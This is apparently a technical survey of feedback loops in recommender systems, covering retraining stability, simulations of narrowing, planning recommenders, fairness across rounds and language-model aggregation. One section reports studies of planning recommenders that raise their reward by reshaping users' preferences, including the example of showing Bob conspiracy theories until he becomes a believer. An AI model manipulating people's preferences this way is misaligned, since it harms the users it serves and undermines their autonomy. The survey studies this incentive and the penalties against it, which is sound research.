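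If the environment is periodic, retraining approaches a periodic path instead of a fixed point. For example, suppose a household's own appetite for long films is 1 at weekends and 0 on weekdays, β = 0.5, there is no penalty, and the model is retrained after each weekend and each working week. The predictions come to alternate between 1.33 and 0.67, whatever they were at first. Each model is used in the part of the week after the one it was fitted to, so the prediction is 1.33 on weekdays, when the outcome is 0.67, and 0.67 at weekends, when the outcome is 1.33. A model that took the part of the week as an input would settle on predictions of 2 for weekends and 0 for weekdays.

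### When no single model is stable

Strong responses also cause problems for methods other than retraining. Anagnostides and colleagues show that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is, in the worst case, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. How far above 1 ρ must be for this result to hold depends on the precision required.

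One way around this is to accept a weaker form of stability. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) study no-regret learning methods, whose average loss over many rounds comes to match or beat that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. If a system uses such a method and then picks at random among the models it has produced, the mixture is stable on average, however people respond. A related guarantee holds even if people react to the whole history of recommendations, as listeners may with playlists.

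Training each model on all past rounds instead of only the latest one makes the predictions settle, even for the group that wants only what the system thinks it doesn't want. The predictions are then 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, approaching 0.5. But the group still alternates between nobody wanting the film and everybody wanting it, because the predictions alternate between 0.5 and values below it.

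In their paper on deployments, Farina and Perdomo find such mixtures with far fewer trial models, which matters for platforms that can release only a few dozen a year. They also prove that if ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the mixture their method finds gives a single stable model, so random choice is needed only when the response is strong.

### Several systems predicting the same thing

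Learning in small steps helps a single system, but the steps can add up when several systems learn at once. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies predictors of one outcome, such as hedge funds forecasting the same price. Each prediction pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, and after each round every predictor adjusts its model to reduce its own error. If the adjustments are small enough, the predictors all converge to a stable point, which in this model is also optimal. But for any fixed step size, the system can become chaotic if there are enough predictors or they have enough influence.

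In their simulated example, each model divides a weight of 1 between two features. If all the predictors start out alike, the weight p on the first feature changes as follows:

p′ = p/(p + (1 − p) · exp(u(p − 0.7))), with u = 20η(1 + L)

Near the equilibrium weight of 0.7, each round multiplies the deviation by 1 − 0.21u, where u increases with the predictors' combined influence and the step size. The predictors therefore settle only if u is below about 9.5. If each predictor has an influence of 1 and the step size is 0.05, eight predictors settle but nine do not. With fourteen, a weight that starts at 0.20 moves to 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, and Piliouras and Yu find that it stays chaotic. Reducing the step size to 0.03 makes all fourteen settle.

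The ninth predictor is no different from the other eight, and any one of them would settle if used alone. The model fits traffic apps better than film recommenders, whose predictions tend to be self-fulfilling. The model also doesn't contradict the result on averages, which requires average regret to vanish. That is usually achieved by shrinking the steps over time, whereas here the steps stay the same size.

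### Has the model settled, or are the members well served?

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that predictions can be stable and perfectly calibrated and still have the largest possible error once we count their effects. Perfect calibration means that events predicted at 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time. Suppose a household's chance of enjoying a film always equals the predicted chance. Every prediction is then stable. If the system predicts 50 per cent, the household enjoys half the films, and the average squared error is 0.25, the highest possible in this example.

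Predicting 100 per cent or 0 per cent would bring the error down to 0, though the household would enjoy everything in the first case and hate everything in the second. Both models are performatively optimal because the loss measures only accuracy. For the members' enjoyment to count, the system's designer has to include it in the loss.

Averaging over a group can hide a badly served member even when the model is accurate. Suppose two people watch a film together and the recommender learns from their average enjoyment. Each has a stable signal of 1, but promotion raises one person's enjoyment (β = 1.5) and lowers the other's (β = −0.5). The average β is 0.5, so without any penalty, retraining settles at a prediction of 2. The first person's enjoyment is then 4 and the second's is 0. Their average matches the prediction, so retraining changes nothing, even though the second person would have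 enjoyed the film more if the system had never promoted it.

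## What do experiments, simulations and platform data show?

Experiments show that people often follow what others seem to prefer, and most simulations show consumption narrowing towards fewer items. None of the studies below found a cycle, but hardly any of them could have detected one.

### How far do people follow other people's choices?

In *To Switch or Not To Switch*, Zhu, Huberman and Luon (2011) tested how often people reverse a choice after seeing what others chose. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online tasks, and kept 433 valid responses. Each participant chose between two baby photographs for a product label, or between two loveseats for a friend's living room. Participants then saw the same pair again, with a count of how many other people preferred each picture. The researchers made up the counts so that the picture the participant had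 rejected led by about 2, 5, 10 or 20 to 1.

| When the pair came up again | Participants | Choices reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately, with counts | 147 | 14.1% |
| About a dozen pairs later, with counts | 190 | 32.5% |
| About a dozen pairs later, without counts | 96 | 10.1% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that social influence reversed 22.4 per cent of the delayed choices, the difference between the last two rows. They compare this with 14.1 per cent for immediate choices, but that condition had no control group, so the figure may include some people who changed their minds by themselves. There were probably few such people, because the researchers excluded anyone who gave inconsistent answers when one pair appeared twice in a row without any counts.

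People changed their minds more often when outnumbered 5 or 10 to 1 than when outnumbered 20 to 1, perhaps because people resist overwhelming pressure. This differs from the preference reversal in Day's model, in which people turn against what they consume heavily. The analysis covers only people in the minority, so it can't show whether anyone drops a choice because it is popular, as trend-setters do in a fashion cycle.

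We can roughly guess what a loop would do from the delayed figures. Suppose that 32.5 per cent of the minority and 10.1 per cent of the majority switch sides in every round. A two-to-one majority then grows from 67 per cent to 71, 73 and 74 per cent, and settles at 76. Each round multiplies the gap to 76 per cent by 0.57, and because this factor is positive, the majority never overshoots. This assumes that people keep switching at the same rates however often they have seen the pair, which nobody has tested.

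The experiment could not have detected a cycle, because participants chose only twice from each pair and switching and then switching back takes three choices. Even with a third choice, it would need a control group, because some participants would switch and switch back by chance. If everyone has an independent 10 per cent chance of switching each time, 1 per cent will do so. If the same overall rate of switching comes entirely from a fifth of the participants, who choose at random, 5 per cent will switch and switch back.

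Displayed ratings also influence people. Zhu and colleagues describe a 2003 field experiment in which Cosley and colleagues showed manipulated predictions to users of a film-rating site, and the users' own ratings moved towards those predictions. In Hardt's model, retraining on such partly self-fulfilling predictions makes them converge or diverge, but not alternate.

It is less clear whether people conform more when others' opinions are more uniform. Zhu and colleagues report no significant increase in conformity in two experiments on coffee, but they did find one in an experiment on paper plates. These studies also measure only what people say or choose, and someone may raise a film's rating to agree with others without enjoying the film more.

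### Music Lab: a ranking that listeners change

In the HP experiment, nobody's choice affected what the next person saw. The Music Lab experiments added this link. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reported on 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers. They could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these participants at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

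In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants who could see the download counts got a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top. That column is a group recommender, like a forum's front page.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger when songs appeared in a ranked column. Songs independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

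The experiment by Salganik and colleagues is good evidence that the same people and songs can lead to different outcomes, depending on what the first few listeners happen to download. It doesn't provide evidence that any one world kept changing, and the researchers recruited so many participants partly to make sure that each world had reached a reasonably steady state.

False popularity can become real in the same way. In an experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the songs' true popularity and showed listeners the false figures. Most songs then became as popular as the false figures showed, although this did not hold for the market as a whole.

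*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option could recover from a bad start. If enough people ignore popularity and choose the better option, they give later people a reason to choose it too, until it takes the lead. The lead would change once rather than cycle, because the option's popularity and quality would then both attract people.

Music Lab could not have shown a cycle in tastes, because each person took part only once and could not tire of a song and return to it later. The download counts also never fall, which makes the ranking more stable. Once a world has 1,000 downloads, one more can change a song's share by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The leading song might still have changed several times, which anyone could check using the public data on Salganik's *musiclab* page.

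### Simulations of narrowing

Most research on longer loops uses simulated users, because platforms rarely share their data. Three older studies established the main pattern.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. After one round of training, the users' choices became slightly too similar and then recovered. When the system retrained every round, every algorithm except random recommendation made users more alike than ideal recommendations would have, and the extra similarity brought them no benefit.

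*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) started from the ratings of 6,040 users of the film site MovieLens. Recommendations became more concentrated on popular films, and the recorded tastes of women moved towards the average of the mostly male population. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the system's record of people's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves.

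In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2021) use "instability" to mean that an item is popular in one run of a simulation and unpopular in another, as songs were in different Music Lab worlds. They say this sensitivity to the starting point resembles chaos, but leave the connection to future work. It can't be chaos in the strict sense, because the simulation ends once every user has seen all 200 items. Occasionally recommending a random item made the results more consistent between runs and the recommendations more accurate.

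These simulations never offer a user an item they have already consumed. *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems* (Zeng, Yeung and colleagues, 2015) relaxes this restriction. Each simulated user has a fixed number of films and replaces the oldest with another in every round, so a discarded film can return later.

After enough rounds, the distribution of popularity stopped changing. Zeng and colleagues measured its inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are equally popular and approaches 1 when one item gets all the attention. The coefficient began at 0.67 in the MovieLens data. It rose to 0.88 with a recommender that treated two films as similar if many people had watched both. A version that corrected strongly for each film's popularity lowered it to 0.31, but its recommendations were less accurate.

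Switching from the second of these two methods to the first produced the full concentration, but switching back undid only part of it. Once a film has lost all its viewers, the system has no data from which to recommend it. A designer who waits until narrowing is obvious may therefore be unable to reverse it by changing the algorithm.

### Evidence from real platforms

Zeng and colleagues also found that the most popular items at Netflix, Amazon and MovieLens gained popularity relative to niche items over time. This fits the simulations, but it doesn't show what would have happened on these platforms without recommendations.

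Field experiments can make that comparison, and their results are mixed. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* reviews earlier studies, some of which find that recommendations lead individuals to explore more while total demand concentrates on fewer items. Others, including a field experiment on Spotify, find that individual listening becomes less diverse. Studies of politics also disagree. One found no short-term effect of filter bubbles on attitudes, while an audit of YouTube found that chains of recommendations increased exposure to extreme content.

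*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) combines a model of drift with an experiment at Facebook. In the model, people come to like an item more if they already lean towards it and less if they lean away from it, and the recommender keeps adjusting to their preferences. The only fixed point is complete indifference, and it is unstable. From any other start, the inferred preferences become stronger in every round. They never return to an earlier state, so the loop drifts without cycling.

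In the experiment, showing people fewer potentially objectionable videos increased engagement by up to 2 per cent. This suggests that the original recommendations included too many of them, even if engagement were the only goal. But the increase doesn't show whether people's tastes had drifted before the recommendations changed or moved back afterwards.

### The diversity paradox

The diversity paradox is the finding that recommendations make each person's consumption more varied but everyone's combined consumption less varied. *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, from February 2026, examines it with more recommenders than the older simulations used, and with regular retraining.

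The simulation starts from real data on purchases of 1,448 items by 1,021 Amazon customers and on listening to 9,254 artists by 366 users of the music site Last.fm. It tests eight recommenders, six of which learn only from who consumed what, while the other two also use information about the users and items. Each recommender trains on four months of real data, with two further months for tuning and testing. It then runs for 24 simulated months and retrains at the end of each month. In the second year, it retrains on the latest twelve months and the original data.

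Simulated people buy or listen as often as their real counterparts did on the same day. Each time, they follow the recommender with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, of 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent. When they follow it, they pick from a list of 20 recommendations, favouring those with higher scores. When they don't, they pick from a list of generally popular items (40 per cent), items they often chose before (40 per cent) and items new to them (20 per cent). The researchers ran every combination five times.

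The study measures diversity by the Gini coefficient, where a lower coefficient means more diversity. The results depend on whether we compare different adoption rates at the end or follow one rate over time.

| | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher adoption, after 24 months** | | |
| Individual diversity | slightly higher for many recommenders | much higher |
| Collective diversity | lower | little changed |
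| **Over 24 months, at a fixed adoption rate** | | |
| Individual diversity | falls steadily | falls, then starts to level off |
| Collective diversity | falls, but more and more slowly | falls, but more and more slowly |
| Similarity between users | rises | falls very slightly |

The strongest collective effect came from SpectralCF, a recommender based on patterns in the whole network of users and items. On Amazon, its collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In one illustration, raising adoption from 20 to 80 per cent increased purchases of coffee by 36 per cent and cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86 per cent.

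The gain in individual diversity on Last.fm is less impressive than it looks because the individual coefficient measures how evenly people divide their listening among artists they have already played. It can improve without anyone discovering a new artist, which is essentially what happened with SpectralCF.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* concludes that the paradox comes largely from comparing end states. On this view, adoption affects the initial diversity of a person's consumption, but the feedback loop then reduces that diversity at every adoption rate.

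The second half of this conclusion is doubtful because one of the adoption rates is zero, which means nobody follows the recommender. If individual diversity also falls in that case, recommendations can't be the whole cause. The simulated people narrow their own choices, since they draw on their past choices and give more weight to popularity as their consumption becomes more concentrated.

The measure may also contribute to the decline. Suppose someone with fixed tastes plays artist A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. Their Gini coefficient is 0 after the first play, when they have heard only one artist, and approaches 0.33 as plays accumulate. If the study counts each person's whole history, as its definition implies, some of the decline would occur even if nobody's behaviour changed.

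The comparison between adoption rates is therefore better evidence about the effects of recommenders than the decline over time. It supports collective narrowing on Amazon, but not a general loss of individual diversity.

Creators also adapt, and this can change which recommendation methods work. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models users who move towards content they like and away from content they dislike, and creators who move towards users who like their work and away from those who don't. If every creator always has some chance of reaching every user, and neither side adapts too fast, almost every starting point leads to a single cluster or two opposite ones. So random recommendations, which helped in Burghardt and Lerman's simulation, can cause polarisation here. In simulations with 50 creators, recommending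 only each user's ten best matches halved a measure of polarisation but left each user with almost no variety. The clusters are permanent once they form, so this model also drifts until it settles, instead of cycling.

### Would a cycle have shown up?

Whether a simulation can detect a cycle depends on what it allows to change and what it reports.

| Simulation | Rounds | Can tastes change? | Can a user get an item again? | Main results |
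|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | 100 | No | No | Paths |
| Mansoury and colleagues | 20 | No, only the record of them | No | Paths |
| Burghardt and Lerman | 200 | No | No | Paths and differences between runs |
| Zeng and colleagues | Until popularity settled | No | Yes | Mostly end states |
| *The Diversity Paradox revisited* | 24 | Partly, through popularity and past choices | Yes | Paths and end states |
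| Lin and colleagues | 1,000 | Yes | Yes, from the same creator | Paths and end states |

The first three simulations could not have produced a cycle in which people tire of an item and later return to it. Lin and colleagues let tastes change but do not include boredom. The absence of cycles in these four studies therefore follows largely from their assumptions.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* had a better chance of detecting cycles, since it allows repeat consumption and reports monthly results. Its individual Gini coefficient rose without reversing, which is evidence against large swings in how concentrated people's consumption was. But a Gini coefficient measures only how unequal the shares are, not which item has the largest share. For example, 100 plays a month could be divided among three items as follows.

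| Month | A | B | C | Gini coefficient for the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 10 | 70 | 20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 0.40 |
| All three | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The favourite changes every month, but the monthly coefficient stays constant. The coefficient for the whole period is 0, so a researcher who looked only at the total might conclude that the group had varied and balanced tastes. The steady state that Zeng and colleagues found has the same problem, because the distribution of popularity can stay the same while the most popular film keeps changing.

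Monthly figures would also miss faster cycles. A household that alternates between A and B every evening watches each about 15 times a month, so its monthly totals hardly change. Averaging over many people hides slower cycles too, unless their cycles are synchronized.

The evidence for narrowing is therefore much stronger than the evidence for cycling, partly because researchers have measured narrowing. None of these studies follows the same real group through repeated shared recommendations. Music Lab comes closest because real listeners used a shared ranking, but the listeners were different people each time.

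A direct test would follow the same households over many evenings, ask every member to rate all the available films each evening, and report each household's ratings over time separately. Some households would watch films in a fixed order, while the others would watch films chosen by a recommender that responds to their ratings. If ratings rise and fall as much in the fixed-order households as in the others, boredom alone can explain the swings. If the swings are larger or last longer in the households with the recommender, the feedback loop is contributing to them.

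## Can planning ahead prevent cycles and drift?

Planning ahead can prevent cycles and drift that would lower the recommender's reward, but it can also cause them when they would raise that reward. Most of the recommenders described so far choose whatever looks best in the current round. A recommender that plans ahead also accounts for how its current choice will change what the group wants later.

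Parkes and Procaccia (2013), in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, model this as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated decisions in which each choice earns a reward and affects the next state. Their social choice version has five parts:

- State: the current preference profile.
- Action: the item the group gets.
- Transitions: the probability of each possible next profile, given the current profile and the item.
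- Reward: a number for each item in each profile. For example, a designer who wants consensus might give 1 for choosing an item that beats every other by majority vote, and 0 otherwise.
- Discount factor: a number γ between 0 and 1. A reward t rounds from now counts γ^t times as much as one today.

A policy here assigns an item to every profile, as a voting rule does, so every policy is a voting rule applied over time. In the two-step loop, the policy is F and the transitions are G. The best policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

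Finding that policy can be hard because there are so many profiles. With three items to rank, three members have 216 possible profiles, and the number for a hundred members has 78 digits. Parkes and Procaccia reduce the number of states by grouping members whose preferences change in the same way and counting how many in each group hold each ranking. If all hundred members belong to one group, and the reward doesn't depend on who holds which ranking, about 97 million states are enough. The planner still has to know the transitions. In *A Dynamic Rationalization of Distance Rationalizability*, Boutilier and Procaccia (2012) warn that these may be impossible to obtain.

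### A stable policy with unstable outputs

If nothing happens by chance, a group with finitely many possible profiles must eventually return to an earlier one, as happens in the loop with whole-number ratings. Every fixed policy therefore ends in a fixed point or a cycle, even if the planner knows the transitions exactly.

This is true of the best policy as well as every other. Solving the planning problem therefore gives the designer a rule that never needs to change, but the rule's outputs may keep changing. (If the transitions involve chance, the profile may also keep moving without ever repeating exactly.)

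For the household that alternated between items A and B out of boredom, a planner that accounted for this boredom and maximised the total rating would choose the same alternation, whatever the discount factor. The designer could prevent this by subtracting more than 2.5 points from the planner's objective for every switch. The household would then watch A every evening, but the total rating would be lower.

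### Which rewards should the planner add up?

Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, derive the reward from general principles. They describe each member's preferences by numerical utilities, which work like ratings, and impose four axioms:

- Pareto: if every member gives x a higher utility than y, x has a higher reward than y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: whether x has a higher reward than y depends only on the members' utilities for x and y.
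- Invariance: adding a constant to all of one member's utilities, or multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number, doesn't change how the reward ranks the items.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter which member holds which utilities.

A reward that satisfies all four axioms must rank the items in each profile by total utility, as the additive rule does. Invariance is the axiom that excludes least misery. Adding 9 points to all of Adam's ratings in the example with John, Adam and Mary would switch the least-misery choice from G to A but leave the order of the totals unchanged.

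Kulkarni and Neth call a reward quasi-utilitarian if it equals f(total utility), where f is any strictly increasing function. A long-run quasi-utilitarian policy maximises the expected value of

f(total now) + γ · f(total next round) + γ² · f(total the round after) + …

The choice of f makes no difference in a single round, because a higher total always gives a higher reward. But it can determine whether a planner chooses a fixed point or a cycle. Suppose one policy gives the group a total of 4 every evening, and another gives 9 and 0 on alternate evenings. If f leaves the totals as they are, the cycle is better, because it averages 4.5 and the fixed point gets 4. If f takes the square root, the fixed point is better, because it gets 2 and the cycle averages 1.5. Both versions of f satisfy the axioms, so the axioms don't determine how much weight to give steadiness.

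The derivation also has a gap. The axioms restrict only how the reward ranks items within one profile, but a planner compares rewards across profiles. A designer could add a bonus of 100 in every profile where everyone loves thrillers, whatever the group watches, and all four axioms would still hold. The bonus would give the planner a strong incentive to make everyone love thrillers. Kulkarni and Neth state in their theorem that a single f applies to all profiles, which would rule out this bonus, but their proof shows only that reward and total utility agree within each profile.

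### Should a planner ever overrule everyone?

Suppose that a group chooses between two options. Option x gives a total of 2 now and nothing later. Option y gives 1 now and 2 in every later round. Every member prefers x today. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are

x: 2

y: 1 + 0.9 · 2 + 0.9² · 2 + … = 1 + 18 = 19

The planner therefore picks y, although everyone now prefers x. It would do so with any discount factor above one third.

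Parkes and Procaccia would not allow this. Their main example is MoveOn, a campaigning organisation whose members' preferences change after it adopts a cause. They argue that members would be outraged if they all preferred one cause and the organisation chose another. They therefore look for the best policy among those that never choose an option when everyone prefers a particular alternative. In the example, such a policy has to pick x and earns 2.

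Kulkarni and Neth reply that this restriction may suit a series of votes but is not compelling when the aim is long-run welfare. Their own Pareto axiom applies to the reward in a single round, where x scores higher than y, and doesn't require the policy to choose x.

Which side is more convincing depends on why y does so well later. Perhaps y is a series with a slow first episode, and the members would choose it if they knew how good it becomes. Their preference for x is then only about tonight, and the planner isn't really overruling them. But perhaps y does well because it changes their tastes in a way they would reject if they knew about it in advance. Vanberg drew a similar contrast between learning the piano and taking up smoking. The numbers are 2 and 19 in both cases, so the planner can't distinguish them. Asking the members to compare whole plans, instead of tonight's options, would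 help.

The restriction also protects members less than it seems to, because it limits what the planner may choose in each profile but not which profiles the planner leads the group into. Suppose a designer wants the group to watch a film that everyone currently likes less than another. The planner cannot choose that film today, but it can choose other films that lead the group to like it.

### Planners that gain by changing people

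The main objection to planning is that a planner rewarded for future satisfaction may gain by making people easier to satisfy. Boutilier and Procaccia describe a process in which this happens, though they use it to justify certain voting rules. The planner earns one point for each member whose favourite it chooses, and choosing an item may make it other members' favourite. Boutilier and Procaccia show that the best policy picks the item closest to unanimous support, and describe this as partly "nudging" society towards consensus.

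In the simplest case, whatever the group gets becomes everyone's favourite in the next round. If six of ten members favour A and four favour B, then with a discount factor of 0.9, choosing A is worth 6 + 90 = 96 and choosing B is worth 4 + 90 = 94. Either choice leads to a fixed point with full agreement, so the reward depends only slightly on what the group wanted at the start.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tests the incentive on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. The users start near 130°. They behave more predictably in some parts of the circle, where a recommender could earn more engagement from them. The paper compares a planner with a myopic recommender, which considers only the current round.

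They also trained a penalised version of each, which gave equal weight to engagement, how well the items suited users' initial preferences, and how well they suited the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations.

| Score | Myopic | Planner | Penalised myopic | Penalised planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
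| By preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised planner drove users' preferences into one small region. It got the most engagement, but by recommending items that users would not have valued under either of the other two sets of preferences. The myopic recommender caused the same drift, but less of it.

The penalty worked, but it cut the planner's engagement by 30 per cent, to below that of the ordinary myopic recommender, which does not plan. The penalised planner's success on the other two scores is unsurprising, since it was trained on them. Because the researchers chose a setting in which changing people would be rewarded, the experiment shows that the incentive to change people can affect a recommender, but not how often it does.

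Applying such a penalty to real people requires predicting how a new recommender would change them. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to do this from simulated users' past choices. When they also used this model to train the planners, it correctly ranked the penalised planner above the unpenalised one. But for the unpenalised planner, which most needed correcting, it estimated a combined score of 7.17, more than twice the true figure of 3.36.

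### Whose preferences should count?

The main example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is an AI system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later exposure at +100. A planner that adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time of each exposure gets a positive total from showing him the theories if it looks at least three rounds ahead.

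Their theorem generalises this to cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences, nothing happens by chance, and only a particular action by the system can change the first set into the second, permanently. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a planner that looks far enough ahead will make the change, however much reward it loses at first. Option y, like Bob's conversion, brings a small loss now and a gain in every later round. The 2024 paper notes that the formal structure alone may not be enough to tell which changes are legitimate.

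Shortening the planning horizon removes some of these incentives but not all. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a myopic recommender keeps choosing it, while one that plans ahead may avoid it. Planning can therefore prevent one kind of drift and cause another in the same system.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose ratings count.

| Ratings that count | Main weakness |
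|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | Rewards changing people when this pays |
| Those held at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Those held at the start | Can lock people into their old preferences, or change them anyway |
| Those people would have had without the system | Can't reward improvements on that path, and may still encourage unwanted influence |
| Those held at each moment, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | May allow little except doing nothing |
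| Those held now, ignoring later rounds | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still lead people away from it |
| All the sets a person could come to have, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | May allow only doing nothing |

In the third row, the system counts only the initial ratings, but it can still have a reason to change them. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate it if he became one. A system that serves his initial preferences will make him a poet and keep him one, even though he is unhappy.

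The penalty from 2022 combined the first, third and fourth objectives. This spreads the risk of choosing a bad objective but doesn't remove their weaknesses. The last objective applies unanimity again, this time to one person's possible selves. If Adam at the start would rather have no recommender, this objective would rule out making him watch A until he likes it, even if his later self is delighted.

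Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer to how a system should weigh a person's earlier and later preferences. They are cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without one. A group makes the problem harder because the designer must also decide how to weigh different members.

### Fairness across rounds

A recommender can also use the past to decide whose turn it is. Sequential group recommendation carries earlier dissatisfaction forward, so that a member who did badly in one round has more influence later. Stratigi, Pitoura and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential group recommendations based on satisfaction and disagreement scores*, measure a member's satisfaction by dividing their ratings of the recommended items by their ratings of the best items they could have had. One of their methods scores each item as

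(1 − α) · average rating + α · rating by the least satisfied member

where α is the gap between the highest and lowest satisfaction in the previous round. It starts at 0.

We can apply this to John, Adam and Mary, assuming they get one item per evening and their ratings never change. Item A gives John and Mary a satisfaction of 1 each and Adam 0.11. Item B gives John 0.4, Adam 1 and Mary 0.5.

| Evening | Least satisfied last time | α | Score of A | Score of B | Score of G | The household watches |
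|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 | A |
| 2 | Adam | 0.89 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 6.0 | B |
| 3 | John | 0.60 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 5.9 | A |
| 4 | Adam | 0.89 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 6.0 | B |

The household alternates between A and B, as it did when its members got bored, but now nobody's tastes change. This isn't circular optimisation, because moving from A to B lowers the total rating from 21 to 18. The recommender still switches to B to make up for Adam's bad evening.

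Rotation can also be fairer than a compromise. If the household watched G every evening, Mary would be the least satisfied member, at 0.5. Under rotation, the least satisfied member is Adam, who averages 0.56. Rotation also raises the total rating for every two evenings from 34 points to 39.

*Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh, 2023) considers limits on how long anyone has to wait, as well as fairness over shorter and longer periods. Under the rotation, nobody waits more than two evenings for something they rate at least 9, whereas with G everyone would wait forever.

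The same person can be least satisfied in consecutive rounds, although Stratigi and colleagues state that this will not happen, and it does not happen in the table. Suppose two people rate item P at 10 and 8, and item Q at 5 and 9. After they watch P, α is only 0.11, so P wins again, and the second person is slightly less satisfied than the first every time.

Another of their methods weights each member's ratings by a mixture of that member's average dissatisfaction so far and how far they were behind the most satisfied member last time. After one evening with P, the first person's weight falls to zero, so Q wins. This corrects the imbalance, but the first person drops from 10 to 5 while the second gains only one point.

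*SQUIRREL 2.0* (Hasan, Pervez and colleagues, 2024) learns by trial and error which of six aggregation methods to use in each round, rather than following a fixed formula as the methods above do. It models the problem as a Markov decision process whose state is each member's average satisfaction so far. In tests on groups with four similar members and one outsider, rewarding average satisfaction alone gave the highest satisfaction, but left members further apart in satisfaction than a reward that also accounted for disagreement.

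In those tests, the system never recommended the same film twice, so they could not have shown a household returning to an old favourite. In *Evaluating Diversity in Sequential Group Recommendations*, Zulfiqar, Lenzi and Stefanidis (2025) changed the system to allow repeats.

Hasan and colleagues used existing film ratings, which couldn't change in response to the recommendations. If tastes did respond, a planner could exploit the way these systems measure satisfaction, which is relative to each member's favourite film. A film rated 5 gives a satisfaction of 0.5 to someone whose favourite is a 10, but a satisfaction of 1 to someone who no longer rates anything above 5. The planner could therefore raise a member's satisfaction score by making them enjoy the films they prefer less.

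## How reliably do language models combine a group's preferences?

Recent language models apply a named aggregation rule to a small group almost without error, but without a named rule, they may answer differently each time they see the same ratings. In a loop, this variation matters more than a consistent mistake. A model that always makes the same mistake still gives the loop a fixed F, even if it isn't the F the designer intended. If the model's answers vary, the outputs can keep changing after everybody's ratings have settled.

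Most of the evidence comes from single recommendations, so what it implies for repeated use is inference.

### Applying a named rule

Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, tested four small language models that can run on a local computer. They generated 1,000 groups of two, four or eight members with random ratings of 5 to 50 items, and explained one of four rules for combining the ratings to the model in words. They counted an answer as correct if it included at least one of the winning items under that rule.

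Phi-4, the largest model, was right 83 per cent of the time, Mistral 73 per cent, and Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 56 per cent each. Mistral's score overstates its accuracy, because it listed 3.8 items on average when there were 2.9 true winners. The models did best with the "most pleasure" rule, at 82 per cent, which only requires finding the highest number. They did worst with the "least misery" rule, at 58 per cent, which requires finding the lowest rating of every item and then comparing those.

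Phi-4 was almost perfect with up to 80 ratings, for example when eight members each rated ten items. With 100 or more ratings, all four models got worse, and the layout of the ratings made a large difference. These are Phi-4's scores on menus of 50 items.

| Ratings in the prompt | Listed item by item | Listed member by member | Table with a row per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 59% | 58% |
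| 200 | 53% | 24% | 45% |
| 400 | 40% | 16% | 40% |

Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised Phi-4's overall score on these menus from 57 to 85 per cent. Asking for an explanation, or replacing the item numbers with film titles, changed little.

Newer models do better, at least on small problems. Du told GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus to apply the additive rule and least misery to 250 problems, each with two people and five options, and all 1,500 answers were correct. But Phi-4 also did well on problems with only ten ratings, so the result doesn't show how accurate the newer models would be with 400 ratings.

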